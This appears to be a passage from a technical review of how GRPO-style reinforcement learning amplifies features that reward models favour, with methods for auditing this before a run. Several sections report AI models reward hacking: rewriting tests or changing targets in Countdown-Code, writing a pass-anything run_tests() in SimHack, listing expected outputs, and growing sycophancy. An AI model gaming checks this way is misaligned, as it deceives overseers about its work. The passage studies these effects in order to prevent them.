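The second stage gives wrong answers a reward of zero. For correct answers, a language model labels each reasoning step as useful, mechanical, redundant, a reversion or an error. The reward rises with the share of useful steps, falls with the shares of the other kinds, and is slightly higher for responses with fewer steps. Average accuracy barely changed, rising to 66.4%, but responses shrank from 6,948 tokens to 5,815. Without the factor for fewer steps, they grew to 7,882.

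These rewards create comparisons only for properties that vary between responses. If every response ended with an offer and the judge called it redundant, the penalty would not favour leaving the offer out. The judge's scores depend on shares of a response's steps, so one redundant step lowers the score of a five-step response more than that of a twenty-step one. The penalty could therefore favour longer responses.

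A bonus for variety can help get responses without the offer only if it differs between members of the group. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* points out that in a group of two, the distance between the responses is the same for both, so a bonus based on that distance cancels out.

### When a minor reward becomes the whole signal

Developers often add small reward terms for length, format or style to a correctness reward. When a group contains both correct and wrong answers, correctness usually accounts for most of the differences in reward. When all the answers are correct or all are wrong, the differences come entirely from the other terms. Giving those terms a small weight doesn't limit their influence in these groups under GRPO, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the weight. If seven correct answers earn 1 and a longer correct answer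 earns 0.99, the longer answer gets an advantage of $-2.6$, the same as if it were the only wrong answer in the group.

As a model improves, a length penalty can start to discourage long correct answers. *Think Twice* (Vollmer, 2026), a single researcher's account of building two small language models, describes a length reward that gave long correct solutions negative advantages once more than two thirds of a group was correct. When many answers are wrong, the group's mean reward is low, and a long correct answer scores above it. As more answers become correct, the mean rises above that answer's reward. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) describes the same effect when, for example, 15 of 16 responses are correct.

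When every response in a group is wrong, little besides length distinguishes them. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B with groups of 16 and a bonus for short correct answers, then added a length term for wrong answers with a weight of 0.01, 0.05 or 0.10. All three runs collapsed. At the smallest weight, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 88.8% to 65.4% by step 800, and the average response shrank from 5,553 tokens to 1,005.

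Lee and colleagues attribute the collapse to GRPO's normalization, which they say makes advantages diverge when wrong answers have nearly equal lengths. The advantages can't diverge, because in a group of 16 they never exceed $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.9, though a trivial difference in length can produce advantages of ordinary size. The experiment also leaves the cause uncertain, because one of the two runs without a length term on wrong answers collapsed too. The reward formula printed for the experiment gives longer wrong answers the higher reward, but Lee and colleagues assume in their explanation that shorter ones score higher.

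*DAPO* also penalizes very long responses, but it avoids this problem in tied groups because its filter counts correct answers instead of comparing total rewards. It therefore discards a group of 16 correct answers even if their length penalties differ.

### Easier prompts

Changing the training prompts can make a policy produce responses it would otherwise never sample. Prakash and Buvanesh tested this on the path-finding task their starting model never solved, where each graph has ten branches of ten nodes.

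Prakash and Buvanesh first tried rewarding intermediate steps. They used a second model, which could often solve the task, to judge whether each step had improved the chance of success. About 50% to 60% of the steps then had non-zero advantages, depending on the second model, but the policy never learned the task, and its responses often degenerated into repeated characters or words. They suspect that the second model was too different from the policy for its judgments to help.

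Adding an equal number of easier problems, with five branches of five nodes each, did work. The model sometimes solved these, so responses to the same problem received different rewards. What it learned carried over to the larger graphs, and it eventually began to solve those too, with no change to the algorithm or the reward.

Training with other easy graphs failed. With two branches of five nodes, the model learned to explore only two branches before answering. With five branches of two nodes, it learned to look up the answer directly and never backtrack. In both cases the average training reward levelled off near 0.5 because the model solved only the easy half of the problems.

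When every response ends with an offer, the equivalent would be to add prompts on which some responses leave it out. The reward could then favour those responses, but the model's behaviour on the original prompts would change only if the training generalized to them.

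## Does a reward model's liking for a feature predict that training will exploit it?

A reward model's sensitivity to a feature is, on its own, a poor predictor of whether training will exploit it. Training exploits a feature by increasing it, which can happen only if some of the policy's responses have the feature and others don't, and if the responses that have it receive higher total reward. High sensitivity makes higher reward more likely, but it doesn't affect whether the policy's responses differ in the feature.

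Suppose the reward model in the running example adds 0.5 for each of three features. Every response has the first, 30% have the second and 0.1% have the third. Suppose also that the rest of the reward is unrelated to these features. The table uses the ordinary-gradient formula and the learning rate from the earlier take-off times.

| Starting frequency | Sensitivity | Groups of eight with both kinds | Covariance with reward | Frequency after 1,000 steps |
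| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0.5 | 0% | 0 | 100% |
| 30% | 0.5 | 94% | 0.105 | 99.3% |
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 0.8% | 0.0005 | 0.12% |

The three features would look equally risky in an audit that measured only sensitivity. Training exploits only the second, whose frequency passes 50% within 25 steps. The first may be a serious flaw, but this run cannot make it more common.

Sensitivity can also mispredict whether a feature will become more or less common. In the earlier worked example, a rewarded offer becomes less common at first if it tends to accompany weak answers. In the hint experiment by Soubki and colleagues, copying a hint became more common even though it earned no reward in itself.

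*One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that even state-of-the-art reward models have biases involving sycophancy, overconfidence and the writing styles of particular models. It lists the risk that a policy may receive inflated rewards because the reward model prefers a familiar style. Inflation shared equally by all responses would cancel in the advantages, so only differences in how strongly responses show the style could push training towards more of it.

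### Forecasts from sensitivity and from covariance

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, compared the two kinds of prediction directly. They retrained eight copies of a reward model, each with a different mix of preferences for headers and bold text, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources. A ninth copy kept the original preferences as a control. They then trained six versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter policy against each of the nine copies for 200 steps, for a total of 54 runs.

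Before any of these runs, they sampled responses from each policy and made two forecasts:

$$\Delta s_k \approx \kappa\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}(f_k, \Delta r \mid x)\big], \qquad \Delta s \approx \kappa\,\Sigma\,\Delta\delta$$

Here $s_k$ is the average amount of feature $k$ in a response, $f_k$ is the amount in one response, $\Delta r$ is the difference between the new and old reward models' scores, and $\kappa$ is a constant fitted to the results. The first forecast uses each feature's covariance with $\Delta r$. The second multiplies the changes in sensitivity, $\Delta\delta$, by the features' covariances with one another, $\Sigma$. The experimenters measured $\Delta\delta$ by deleting a feature and leaving all the other characters unchanged.

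Both forecasts got the direction right in all 20 cases counted, which were those where the forecast had the same sign for all six policies. The covariance forecast explained 82% of the size of the changes, and the sensitivity forecast explained 50%. The sensitivity forecast already includes information about how features vary, so a forecast from sensitivity alone would probably have done worse.

Most of the gap came from length. The reward models with a stronger preference for formatting could also favour longer responses, but shortening a response always changes something else about it. Adding sensitivity to content, measured by deleting a random sentence, raised the second forecast's share from 50% to 73%.

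Sensitivities also aren't additive. Deleting headers and bold text lowered the original reward model's score by 0.174 standard deviations, and deleting list markers lowered it by 0.028. Deleting all three lowered it by 0.485, which is 2.4 times the sum of the separate drops. An auditor who tested one kind of formatting at a time would badly underestimate the reward for having any formatting.

Wang and colleagues excluded the most extreme runs from the comparison under a rule they had set beforehand. In those runs, which trained against two of the eight edited reward models, responses lengthened until 48% and 30% of them hit the limit. The gap between the forecasts was narrower in a replication, at 66% against 59%. The covariance forecast also explained 66% of the changes after three real upgrades to the reward model, with $\kappa$ kept at its value from the first experiment.

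### The same reward model on different responses

A reward model's measured sensitivity to a feature also depends on which responses an auditor edits. On responses from a policy before reinforcement learning, one retrained reward model penalized list markers by 0.94 standard deviations more than the control did. The difference was only 0.20 on responses from the policies that were about to train against that model.

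In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show how this can mislead developers who try to remove a bias. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and subtracted 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens. Responses became shorter, as intended, but also more confident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Without the length penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels.

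The reward model was the same in every condition, so its preference for confidence cannot explain the difference by itself. The length penalty changed which responses received a higher total reward. One plausible reason is that caveats take up tokens, so the penalty also favours leaving them out.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of audit responses can show whether an edit removed a bias, moved it to another feature or overcorrected, even if the auditor knows each response's true reward. None of the 30 published bias-removal works they reviewed reported the evidence needed to show that a bias had been removed.

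### Agreement and goblins

Researchers have measured both the reward for a bias towards agreeing with mistaken users and models' later behaviour. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) used prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts.

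Shapira and colleagues then used best-of-$N$ sampling to pick the highest-scoring of a fine-tuned model's free-form responses. As $N$ grew, agreement with the user rose on prompts where the reward model scored it higher and fell on the others. A single figure for the bias would have hidden this split. The model was also more sycophantic after PPO training than before. They report that result only for all prompts together, so it is weaker evidence that the reward gap on a particular prompt predicts how training will change the model's responses to it.

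OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Investigators later compared outputs for the same training task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". A reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality scored the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of the mentions of "goblin".

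The within-task comparison measured which outputs received more total reward, so it did not isolate the word's own contribution. OpenAI looked for the cause only after noticing the habit, so the case shows that such an association can accompany a large rise in the word's use, but not how often similar associations occur without one.

### Cheating in Countdown-Code

An automatic checker gives a cleaner test, because the reward for cheating is known exactly. In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a model must combine numbers to reach a target. The model receives one file with the numbers and target and another with the test, and it returns edited versions of both. If the test passes, the model earns a reward of 1, apart from a small reward for format. It can solve the problem, change the target or rewrite the test so that anything passes, all for the same reward. A separate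 check, not used in training, identified the cheats.

Of eight models trained with GRPO on this reward, only two learned to cheat. One was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which ended up cheating on about 60% of problems. The larger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did not learn to cheat and got better at the real task.

The result changed when the 7B model first learned from 15,599 worked answers by OpenAI's o4-mini. About 187 of these (1.2%) contained unprompted cheats. The same reinforcement learning then made cheating almost universal.

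| Model | Supervised examples first? | Starting rate of cheating | Final rate, temperature 0 | Final rate, temperature 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | no | no figure given | 60.7% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | yes, 1.2% cheats | "nearly zero" | 96.3% | 85.0% |

To check that the cheats in the worked answers were responsible, Khalifa and colleagues removed them and repeated the training. Cheating stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78% of problems without cheating. The examples also seem to have determined how the model cheated. The 7B model almost always rewrote the test, while the 3B model, which had seen no examples, always changed the target.

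The share of cheats mattered as well as their presence. In another experiment, smaller models learned from 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. All three models cheated earlier when the share was higher. Llama-3.2-3B eventually reached a cheating rate of about 80% at every share, so for that model the share affected only the timing. Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% with the lowest share but reached around half with the higher shares.

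Llama-3.2-3B stayed below 20% after learning from the full set of worked answers. That set contained more cheats than the 5% set (about 187 versus 100), but they made up a much smaller fraction of it. This suggests that the fraction of cheats matters more than their number, although the two experiments also differed in how much clean data the model saw.

Even a starting tendency to cheat does not guarantee that reinforcement learning will amplify it. Llama-3.1-8B was trained on the same contaminated examples, but its cheating rate stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that differences in earlier training may be responsible.

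The incentive to cheat also depends partly on how often the model succeeds honestly. If a cheat always earns 1 and other responses succeed with probability $s$, the gap in average reward is $1-s$. The gap is 0.9 for a model that solves 10% of the problems and 0.1 for one that solves 90%, even though a cheat earns the same reward in both cases.

### Predicting when cheating takes over

Forecasting exploitation therefore requires tracking how the policy changes during training. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) does this for programming problems with a known loophole. The prompt states that a function called `run_tests()` will evaluate the solution but doesn't show the function. The model can earn full reward by writing its own version that passes any solution. The aim is to predict the onset of cheating, defined as the first training step at which the model cheats in at least half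 of its responses.

How often a policy cheated before training didn't determine how soon cheating became common. In one comparison, the policy that cheated more before training took longer to reach a 50% cheating rate. The timing also varied widely between runs from the same policy when the experimenters changed the order of problems, the number of responses per problem or the learning rate.

SimHack is a small simulator that leaves out the language model altogether. For each problem, it stores the probabilities that a response will be correct, cheat or do something else, estimated from samples of the starting policy. At each simulated step, it draws responses from these probabilities and computes GRPO-style advantages. Apart from a smoothing term, it then updates the probabilities by

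$$\Delta_{t+1} = (1 + \eta A_t)\odot \Delta_t + \eta\, b_t$$

where $\Delta_t$ records how far training has shifted each problem's log-odds of a correct answer or a cheat, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\eta$ follows the learning rate. The terms $A_t$ and $b_t$ depend on the sampled responses. $A_t$ strengthens or weakens earlier shifts, and $b_t$ adds new ones, including shifts on problems that weren't in the batch. The simulator learns these effects from a few real training runs.

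Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to predict the median onset for a 4-billion-parameter model in eight training set-ups. The predictions were off by 11.3% on average and had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the actual results. Using five real runs of each set-up to predict five others gave an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67, so even repeated runs of the same set-up vary a great deal.

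One set-up had an error of exactly zero under both methods. Cheating probably never reached 50% there because the learning rate was low, and in such cases the method records the last step as the onset. Without that set-up, the average errors are 12.9% and 26.9%.

In Deng and colleagues' experiments, sampling more responses per problem made cheating start at an earlier training step, which is consistent with the greater chance of sampling a rare cheat. But a step with 64 responses per problem uses four times as many samples as one with 16, so the model did not necessarily train on fewer responses before it learned to cheat.

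Putting easy problems first also led to earlier cheating than many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest this happens because the hard problems come last, when there are few correct answers to compete with the cheats. They used SimHack to choose four other orders of the same problems. In real runs, these orders delayed the onset of cheating by 96.6% on average compared with four standard orders, and the rate of honest solutions before the onset was 4.7% higher in relative terms.

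A second loophole shows that counting cheats in the starting policy's solutions is not enough to predict which ones training will exploit. With this loophole, a solution could earn full reward by passing only the examples printed in the prompt. Among the starting policy's solutions that did so, flawed attempts at a real solution were fairly common, and solutions that simply listed the expected outputs were rarer. Training still made listing the outputs dominant, probably because it passes the examples every time, while a flawed algorithm passes them only sometimes.

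SimHack needs a known exploit, a way to detect it and earlier runs on the same pool of problems. The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, compared with about 49 for one run of the larger model, so the method saves computation only when a developer wants to compare several set-ups.

### Rare features that take off late

A feature that is too rare to matter in one run may dominate a longer one. *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), from Prime Intellect, a company that runs reinforcement learning for language models, describes an experiment that comes close to keeping the reward equal while varying how often the rewarded feature appears at the start. The researchers asked a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded one word in each run.

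| Rewarded word | Starting frequency | Steps to reach 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

The starting frequency of "copper" is 25 times lower than that of "forgotten", and the time is four times as long. The earlier formulas predict that the time would increase by a factor of about 20 for the ordinary gradient and 2.3 for the natural gradient, so it increased much less than the squared rule suggests.

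The starting frequencies are uncertain, though. All of them are multiples of 1/640, which suggests that the researchers counted words in 640 stories and found "Tuesday" in only one.

Prime Intellect concludes that no feature is too rare to be exploited as long as the policy sometimes produces it. A related experiment gave a hidden reward for the word "silver" in short texts that also had to meet several stated requirements. The share of texts containing the word stayed near 0% for a while, then climbed to about 50% in roughly 20 steps. The variance of the hidden reward peaked within two steps of the point where the share settled above 50%, which is consistent with the formula $p(1-p)$, whose maximum is at $p = 0.5$.

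How quickly "silver" spread depended on the rest of the task. It reached 50% after 38 steps when a response had to meet every requirement to score, which the model almost never managed. It took 47 steps when the only requirement was so easy that the model always met it, and 77 when the model could improve gradually on seven requirements. When responses score about the same on the stated task, the hidden reward accounts for most of the differences in their total reward. Banning the letter "v", which rules out "silver", was meant as a safeguard, but it made the stated task harder, so the hidden word spread more readily.

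A large reward can also make up for a low frequency. Suppose the third feature in the opening table earned 5 points instead of 0.5. By the ordinary-gradient formula, it would go from 0.1% of responses to 50% in about 633 steps, well within the run. At step 500 it would still appear in only 0.5% of responses, so someone who read 50 of them would most likely see none. It would reach 10% only around step 625. GRPO's division would limit the advantage from such a large bonus and delay the rise somewhat.

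Shapira and colleagues point out that sycophancy barely grows if the starting policy almost never agrees with the user, because $p(1-p)$ is then close to zero. This holds under weak optimization, but with a weak KL penalty, the exponential weight on high rewards can outweigh a tiny starting frequency, as it did for the one response in a billion without flattery. They themselves show that a few very high-scoring responses can reverse the direction of change.

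### What changes the variation

*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* notes that exploration determines which behaviours the reward function ever evaluates. Several choices unrelated to the reward model affect exploration.

Supervised examples can introduce a feature before reinforcement learning starts, as they did in Countdown-Code, and can carry it from one model to the next. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins in the supervised data for GPT-5.5. It describes a loop in which training rewards a habit, the model produces it more often, and later models learn from those outputs. A feature that is too rare to spread in one run may therefore be more common at the start of the next.

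Prompts can change a feature's frequency immediately. Models cheated almost every time when Khalifa and colleagues described the loophole in the training prompt, and almost never once the description was removed for testing. Prompts that forbid something can have the opposite effect. In Prime Intellect's experiment, "silver" took off earlier when the prompt said not to write about metals, at step 41 instead of 64 in the 1-billion-parameter model and at step 53 instead of 66 in a larger one. The researchers suspect that mentioning metals made the word more likely.

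The sampling temperature controls how often the model picks unlikely tokens. Deng and colleagues trained at a temperature of 0.7 and sampled only from the most likely tokens that together held 95% of the probability. Suppose one token decides between a common option and a rare one with a probability of 0.1%. A temperature of 0.7 lowers the rare option's probability to about 0.005%, and the 95% cut-off removes it completely. The same policy might therefore show the feature in an audit at temperature 1 but never in training.

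Variation usually shrinks during training. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) tracked entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. As GRPO training on mathematics lowered entropy, responses also became less diverse. Entropy fell on prompts from other subjects too, though by less. A feature can therefore become nearly universal or nearly absent for reasons unrelated to its reward, and either change weakens the training signal for that feature.

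Jin and colleagues found that less diverse training data made the loss of entropy worse, as did making more updates from each batch under the usual clipping limits. Raising the upper limit from 0.2 to 0.28 prevented the loss, because it allowed unlikely tokens with positive advantages to gain more probability from each batch. This helps a model keep finding new solutions, but it would also help a rare exploit become more common.

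### Measurements before a run

An auditor can start by sampling responses from the exact policy that will be trained, using the training prompts, temperature and cut-offs. Wang and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each of 200 prompts. The auditor can then score the responses with the reward model and measure how often each feature appears on each prompt, the share of prompts that have responses both with and without the feature, and the gap in total reward between those two groups. These measurements give the covariance between the feature and reward, which is a better basis than sensitivity for ranking features that are common enough to measure.

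If none of those 3,200 responses has a feature, the sample provides no estimate of the covariance, though the feature's frequency could still be as high as about 0.1%. The auditor can instead measure sensitivity by writing the feature into some of the policy's own responses and recording the change in score. The auditor can then combine sensitivity with the upper limit on frequency to estimate whether the feature could become common within the planned run.

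Best-of-$N$ sampling gives a quick preview of what training may favour. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing at least two policies, with either best-of-$N$ or actual training, and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy alongside accuracy. This catches side effects on features the developer wasn't trying to change. Best-of-$N$ is less useful for rare features, since a feature that appears in 0.1% of responses has only a 6% chance of appearing in a group of 64.

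The supervised data also need checking, because 1.2% of examples was enough to change the outcome in Countdown-Code. If the auditor already knows of an exploit and can detect it automatically, a few small training runs can provide the data for a simulator such as SimHack.

These measurements describe the policy before training and go out of date. Wang and colleagues also used covariance to forecast how each edit to the reward model would affect the gap between its scores and those of stronger reward models. Over the first 30 steps, the forecast ranked the edits with a correlation of 0.94. By step 200, the ranking of the experimental edits had reversed. Before the run, an auditor should therefore choose the checkpoints at which to repeat the measurements.

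## Can a feature change even though every response has it?

A feature that every response has can still change, because the proof that a shared reward has no effect covers only the expected update from one prompt, when every response earns the same reward and the objective contains no other terms. Real training usually breaks at least one of these conditions. A language model also gives every possible response some probability, so a feature that appears in every sampled response may have a true frequency of 99.9%, and influences from outside that sample can still lower it.

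### Presence and strength

Suppose every response flatters the user, but some more than others. A reward model adds 0.2 for each point on a four-point scale of flattery. Four responses are equally likely and otherwise equally good, and the step size $\eta$ is 0.1.

| Response | Strength of flattery | Bonus | Advantage | Factor $w$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.99 |
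| 3 | 3 | 0.6 | +0.1 | 1.01 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.8 | +0.3 | 1.03 |

The update leaves the frequency of flattery at 100% but raises its average strength from 2.5 to 2.525. The assumption that fails here is that all the responses earn the same reward. The covariance rule holds for any number measured on a response, including strength, so it proves that average strength can change this way. It also gives the size of the change, which is $\eta$ times the bonus per point times the variance of strength, or $0.1 \times 0.2 \times 1.25 = 0.025$.

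Language models show the effect too: the covariance forecasts by Wang and colleagues, described earlier, concerned the amount of formatting in a response.

The same arithmetic applies to reducing a habit that appears in every response. A flat penalty of 3 points for any flattery cancels out, but a penalty of 0.2 for each point of strength makes mild flattery more common. If the policy then starts to produce some responses without flattery, the flat penalty begins to work too.

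### Updates from other prompts

All prompts share the model's parameters, so an update that comes from one prompt also changes the responses to others. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, use a known formula for this, which is exact for very small steps along the true gradient:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x'} \mathrm{Cov}_{y' \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x')}\big[R(x',y'),\; K\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)\big]$$

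Here $N$ is the number of prompts, and $K$ is the dot product of two log-probability gradients. $K$ is positive when making response $y'$ to prompt $x'$ more likely also makes response $y$ to prompt $x$ more likely. If every response to $x$ earns the same reward, the term for $x$ is zero, but the terms for the other prompts remain. Those terms would vanish only if each prompt had its own parameters.

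Suppose the policy ends 99.9% of its answers to coding questions with an offer of help, but only half of its poems. Penalizing the offer then lowers its frequency on poems to 1%. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves, in a simplified model, that when training on one prompt changes the log-odds of a strategy there, its log-odds on another prompt change by a constant $c$ times that amount. With $c = 0.5$, the offer's frequency on coding questions falls to 99.0%, and with $c = 1$ it falls to 91%. At 91%, more than half of all groups of eight coding answers contain both kinds of response, compared with 0.8% before, so the coding questions now provide their own training signal.

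Li and colleagues measured this kind of transfer in a transformer with 101,706 parameters. It learned 64 single-digit multiplications, and for each one a faulty checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. Both answers earned the same reward, so the reward on that prompt favoured neither. The researchers varied how many prompts had the same accepted wrong answer, while keeping the number of wrong answers the checker accepted per prompt fixed.

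Before reinforcement learning, the accepted wrong answer made up about 12.8% of the model's accepted answers. After training, its share was 2.5% when each prompt had a different accepted wrong answer and 16.0% when all 64 prompts had the same one. Because the prompts share parameters, training on a prompt where an answer is rejected lowers that answer's probability on every prompt, and training on a prompt where it is accepted raises it.

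The 16.0% is an average over ten runs whose final values ranged from 2% to 56%. The contrast was much clearer at three times the learning rate, where the universally accepted answer gained 60 percentage points and answers accepted on only one prompt lost about 10. GRPO with groups of eight gave a similar contrast. When Li and colleagues gave each prompt its own copy of the transformer, the effect of sharing a wrong answer between prompts almost disappeared.

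This matters for deciding which checker errors to fix. In another test, one fix removed a wrong answer that the checker accepted on every prompt, and the other removed an equal number of scattered errors. True accuracy ended at 98.7% after the first fix and 90.9% after the second. The gap grew to 38 points at the higher learning rate.

Transfer also occurs in ordinary language models. In the hint experiment by Soubki and colleagues, models copied wrong hints on test questions because training had rewarded copying on other questions. No general value of $c$ is known, so it has to be measured on each model.

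### Transfer between tasks and between goals

*Physics of RL*, the toy model of reward-seeking described earlier, treats transfer as a coupling between training environments. Each environment has its own probability that the model reasons about reward, its own success rates with and without that reasoning, and a number for how much learning there affects the other environments. In the simplest version, the environments start out alike and affect one another equally, so the system behaves like a single environment with faster learning.

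If reward-seeking transfers, training in every environment reinforces it, so it could become more common even in an environment where it earns no more than the alternative. This is only a toy result.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens when the reward does not distinguish between two features. They trained agents with PPO to reach an object in a maze, such as a red cross. Every goal in that training stage was both red and a cross, so the reward did not determine whether the agent should value the colour or the shape. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first.

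The agents chose consistently enough that a single score per object predicted their more frequent choice in 89.7% of held-out pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Agents trained on a second goal kept some of the value they had learned for the first. If the two goals shared a feature, that feature's value increased and the new feature gained less value.

Brown and Young predict such preferences with a small model that assigns a learned value to each feature. Suppose shape contributes three times as much as colour to learning. After training on red crosses from a neutral start, the model gives a black cross $3/(3+1)$, or 75%, of the red cross's value, and a red ring 25%. Their fitted model has 57 parameters, compared with 4.8 million in each agent. A version fitted only to agents with one training stage also predicted the preferences of agents with two.

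A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so the history effects are real but explain only a small part of the differences. The agents were small image-processing networks, and Brown and Young trained each pipeline once. The results show that an update can spread through similarities that the reward doesn't determine, but they give no estimate for language models.

### Terms that act without reward differences

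A KL penalty can change a universal feature because the penalty itself differs between responses. It charges more for a response whose probability has risen a long way above the reference model's. When one logit $\theta$ controls the offer, the gradient of the reward minus the penalty is

$$p(1-p)\big[\delta - \beta(\theta - \theta_{\text{ref}})\big]$$

where $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's logit. The penalty works like a fine of $\beta(\theta - \theta_{\text{ref}})$ for making the offer. Suppose the reference model makes the offer half of the time, the policy now makes it 99% of the time, and $\beta$ is 0.05. The fine is then $0.05 \times 4.6 = 0.23$ points.

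Training stops changing how often the offer appears once its frequency reaches the optimum derived earlier, where its log-odds exceed the reference model's by $\delta/\beta$. If the offer doesn't affect the reward, this optimum is the reference model's frequency.

The pull has a consistent direction, but the factor $p(1-p)$ makes it weak for near-universal features. An estimate based only on sampled responses can also miss most of the pull when all of them include the offer. The penalty can only undo a change, not start one.

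Returning to the reference model can lower accuracy. In Li and colleagues' experiment, when a different wrong answer was accepted for each prompt, training without a penalty made those answers rarer. Raising $\beta$ to 0.3 brought them back to their original share and lowered true accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

An entropy bonus rewards the policy for spreading its probability more evenly. For a yes-or-no choice, the formula is the same with $\theta_{\text{ref}} = 0$, so the bonus pulls the offer's probability towards 50%. With a coefficient of 0.01, it effectively penalises an offer with 99% probability by 0.046 points. Brown and Young's model of maze agents includes an entropy bonus to stop an agent's value for its goal from growing without limit. In a language model, the bonus favours every unlikely next token, so it can lead to nonsense as easily as to a good answer without the offer.

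Both results follow from differentiating the objective. In the earlier RAGEN-2 experiments, these two terms dominated the updates from prompts with little reward variance.

When responses differ in length, an equal amount per token can add up to an unequal amount per response. The earlier coding-and-poems example showed this for a loss divided by response length. The same kind of choice arises in the reward. If the reward subtracts 1 point for every token, a 30-token response loses 30 points and an 80-token response loses 80.

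*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trains models on a judge model's scores, gives an example. In one condition with a Llama model, summing the reward over the response shortened responses to 29.5 characters by step 80. Averaging it per token kept them at 79.2 characters, close to the starting length, and moved the policy only about a sixth as far in KL divergence.

### Random rewards and clipping

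Training with random rewards tests what happens without useful feedback. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and gave each response a reward of 1 or 0 by coin flip. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers earned the reward.

The model also began to write Python code in its reasoning much more often, although it could not run the code. Before training, 65% of its responses contained code, and with random rewards the share eventually reached 95.6%. The model was right about 61% of the time when it wrote code and at most 35% of the time when it didn't, so this change could account for much of the gain. When Shao and colleagues set every reward to 0, nothing changed, as the proof predicts.

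Random rewards are unrelated to the responses, so the expected policy gradient is zero. Shao and colleagues attributed the consistent change to clipping, which limits how far repeated updates from one batch can move the policy. With the usual limits, a token with a positive advantage contributes no gradient once its probability exceeds 1.2 times its old value, and a token with a negative advantage contributes none once its probability falls below 0.8 times its old value.

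The upper limit favours common tokens. A token with a probability of 90% can never reach 108%, so the limit never stops its growth, while a token at 1% hits the limit at 1.2%. The lower limit has the opposite effect, because it stops rare tokens from falling further. These limits break the assumption that the update follows the plain policy gradient.

*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) proves both effects in a simplified setting. The proof assumes that one token holds nearly all the probability, about 98.7% or more for a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens. In a Qwen2.5-3B model, the top token held more than 99% of the probability at 63% of positions before training and at 86% after 360 steps. A model with random initial weights, which spreads its probability almost evenly, showed no such bias.

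Park and colleagues tested the effect with Adam-style updates by copying a model partway through training and changing only the clipping in its next update. The upper limit lowered entropy by about 0.0015, and the lower limit raised it by about 0.0006. These changes are tiny but can accumulate. With both limits at 0.2, training on random rewards consistently lowered entropy in Qwen, Llama and Olmo models, so options that were already likely became more likely.

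It is less certain that clipping caused the gain in accuracy. Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways, including making only one update per batch, and none of the runs reproduced the steady rise within 650 steps. In further runs without clipping, accuracy rose or fell by chance. But Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that the same model often improved without clipping and could get worse with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the ordinary update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

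The correction could still matter over many updates, because the ordinary update averages to zero under random rewards. If the correction always pointed the same way, its total would grow in proportion to the number of updates, while the total noise would grow only with the square root of that number. A correction 17 times smaller than the noise in each update would match the accumulated noise after about 300 updates.

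Chen and colleagues instead suggest that stronger models benefit from random rewards because mislabelled responses do less damage. A distilled Llama model's score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps without clipping, before its gradients exploded. But in their mathematical account, the expected total advantage of correct responses is zero however strong the model is. The account can therefore explain why stronger models are more stable, but not why they would improve.

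Contamination is another possible cause. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), which reviews the dispute, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete 3.8%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found no meaningful gain from random rewards on newly generated calculations, which the model could not have memorized. The gains also largely disappeared on AIME 2025. *Checking the Checkers* leaves the cause open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping.

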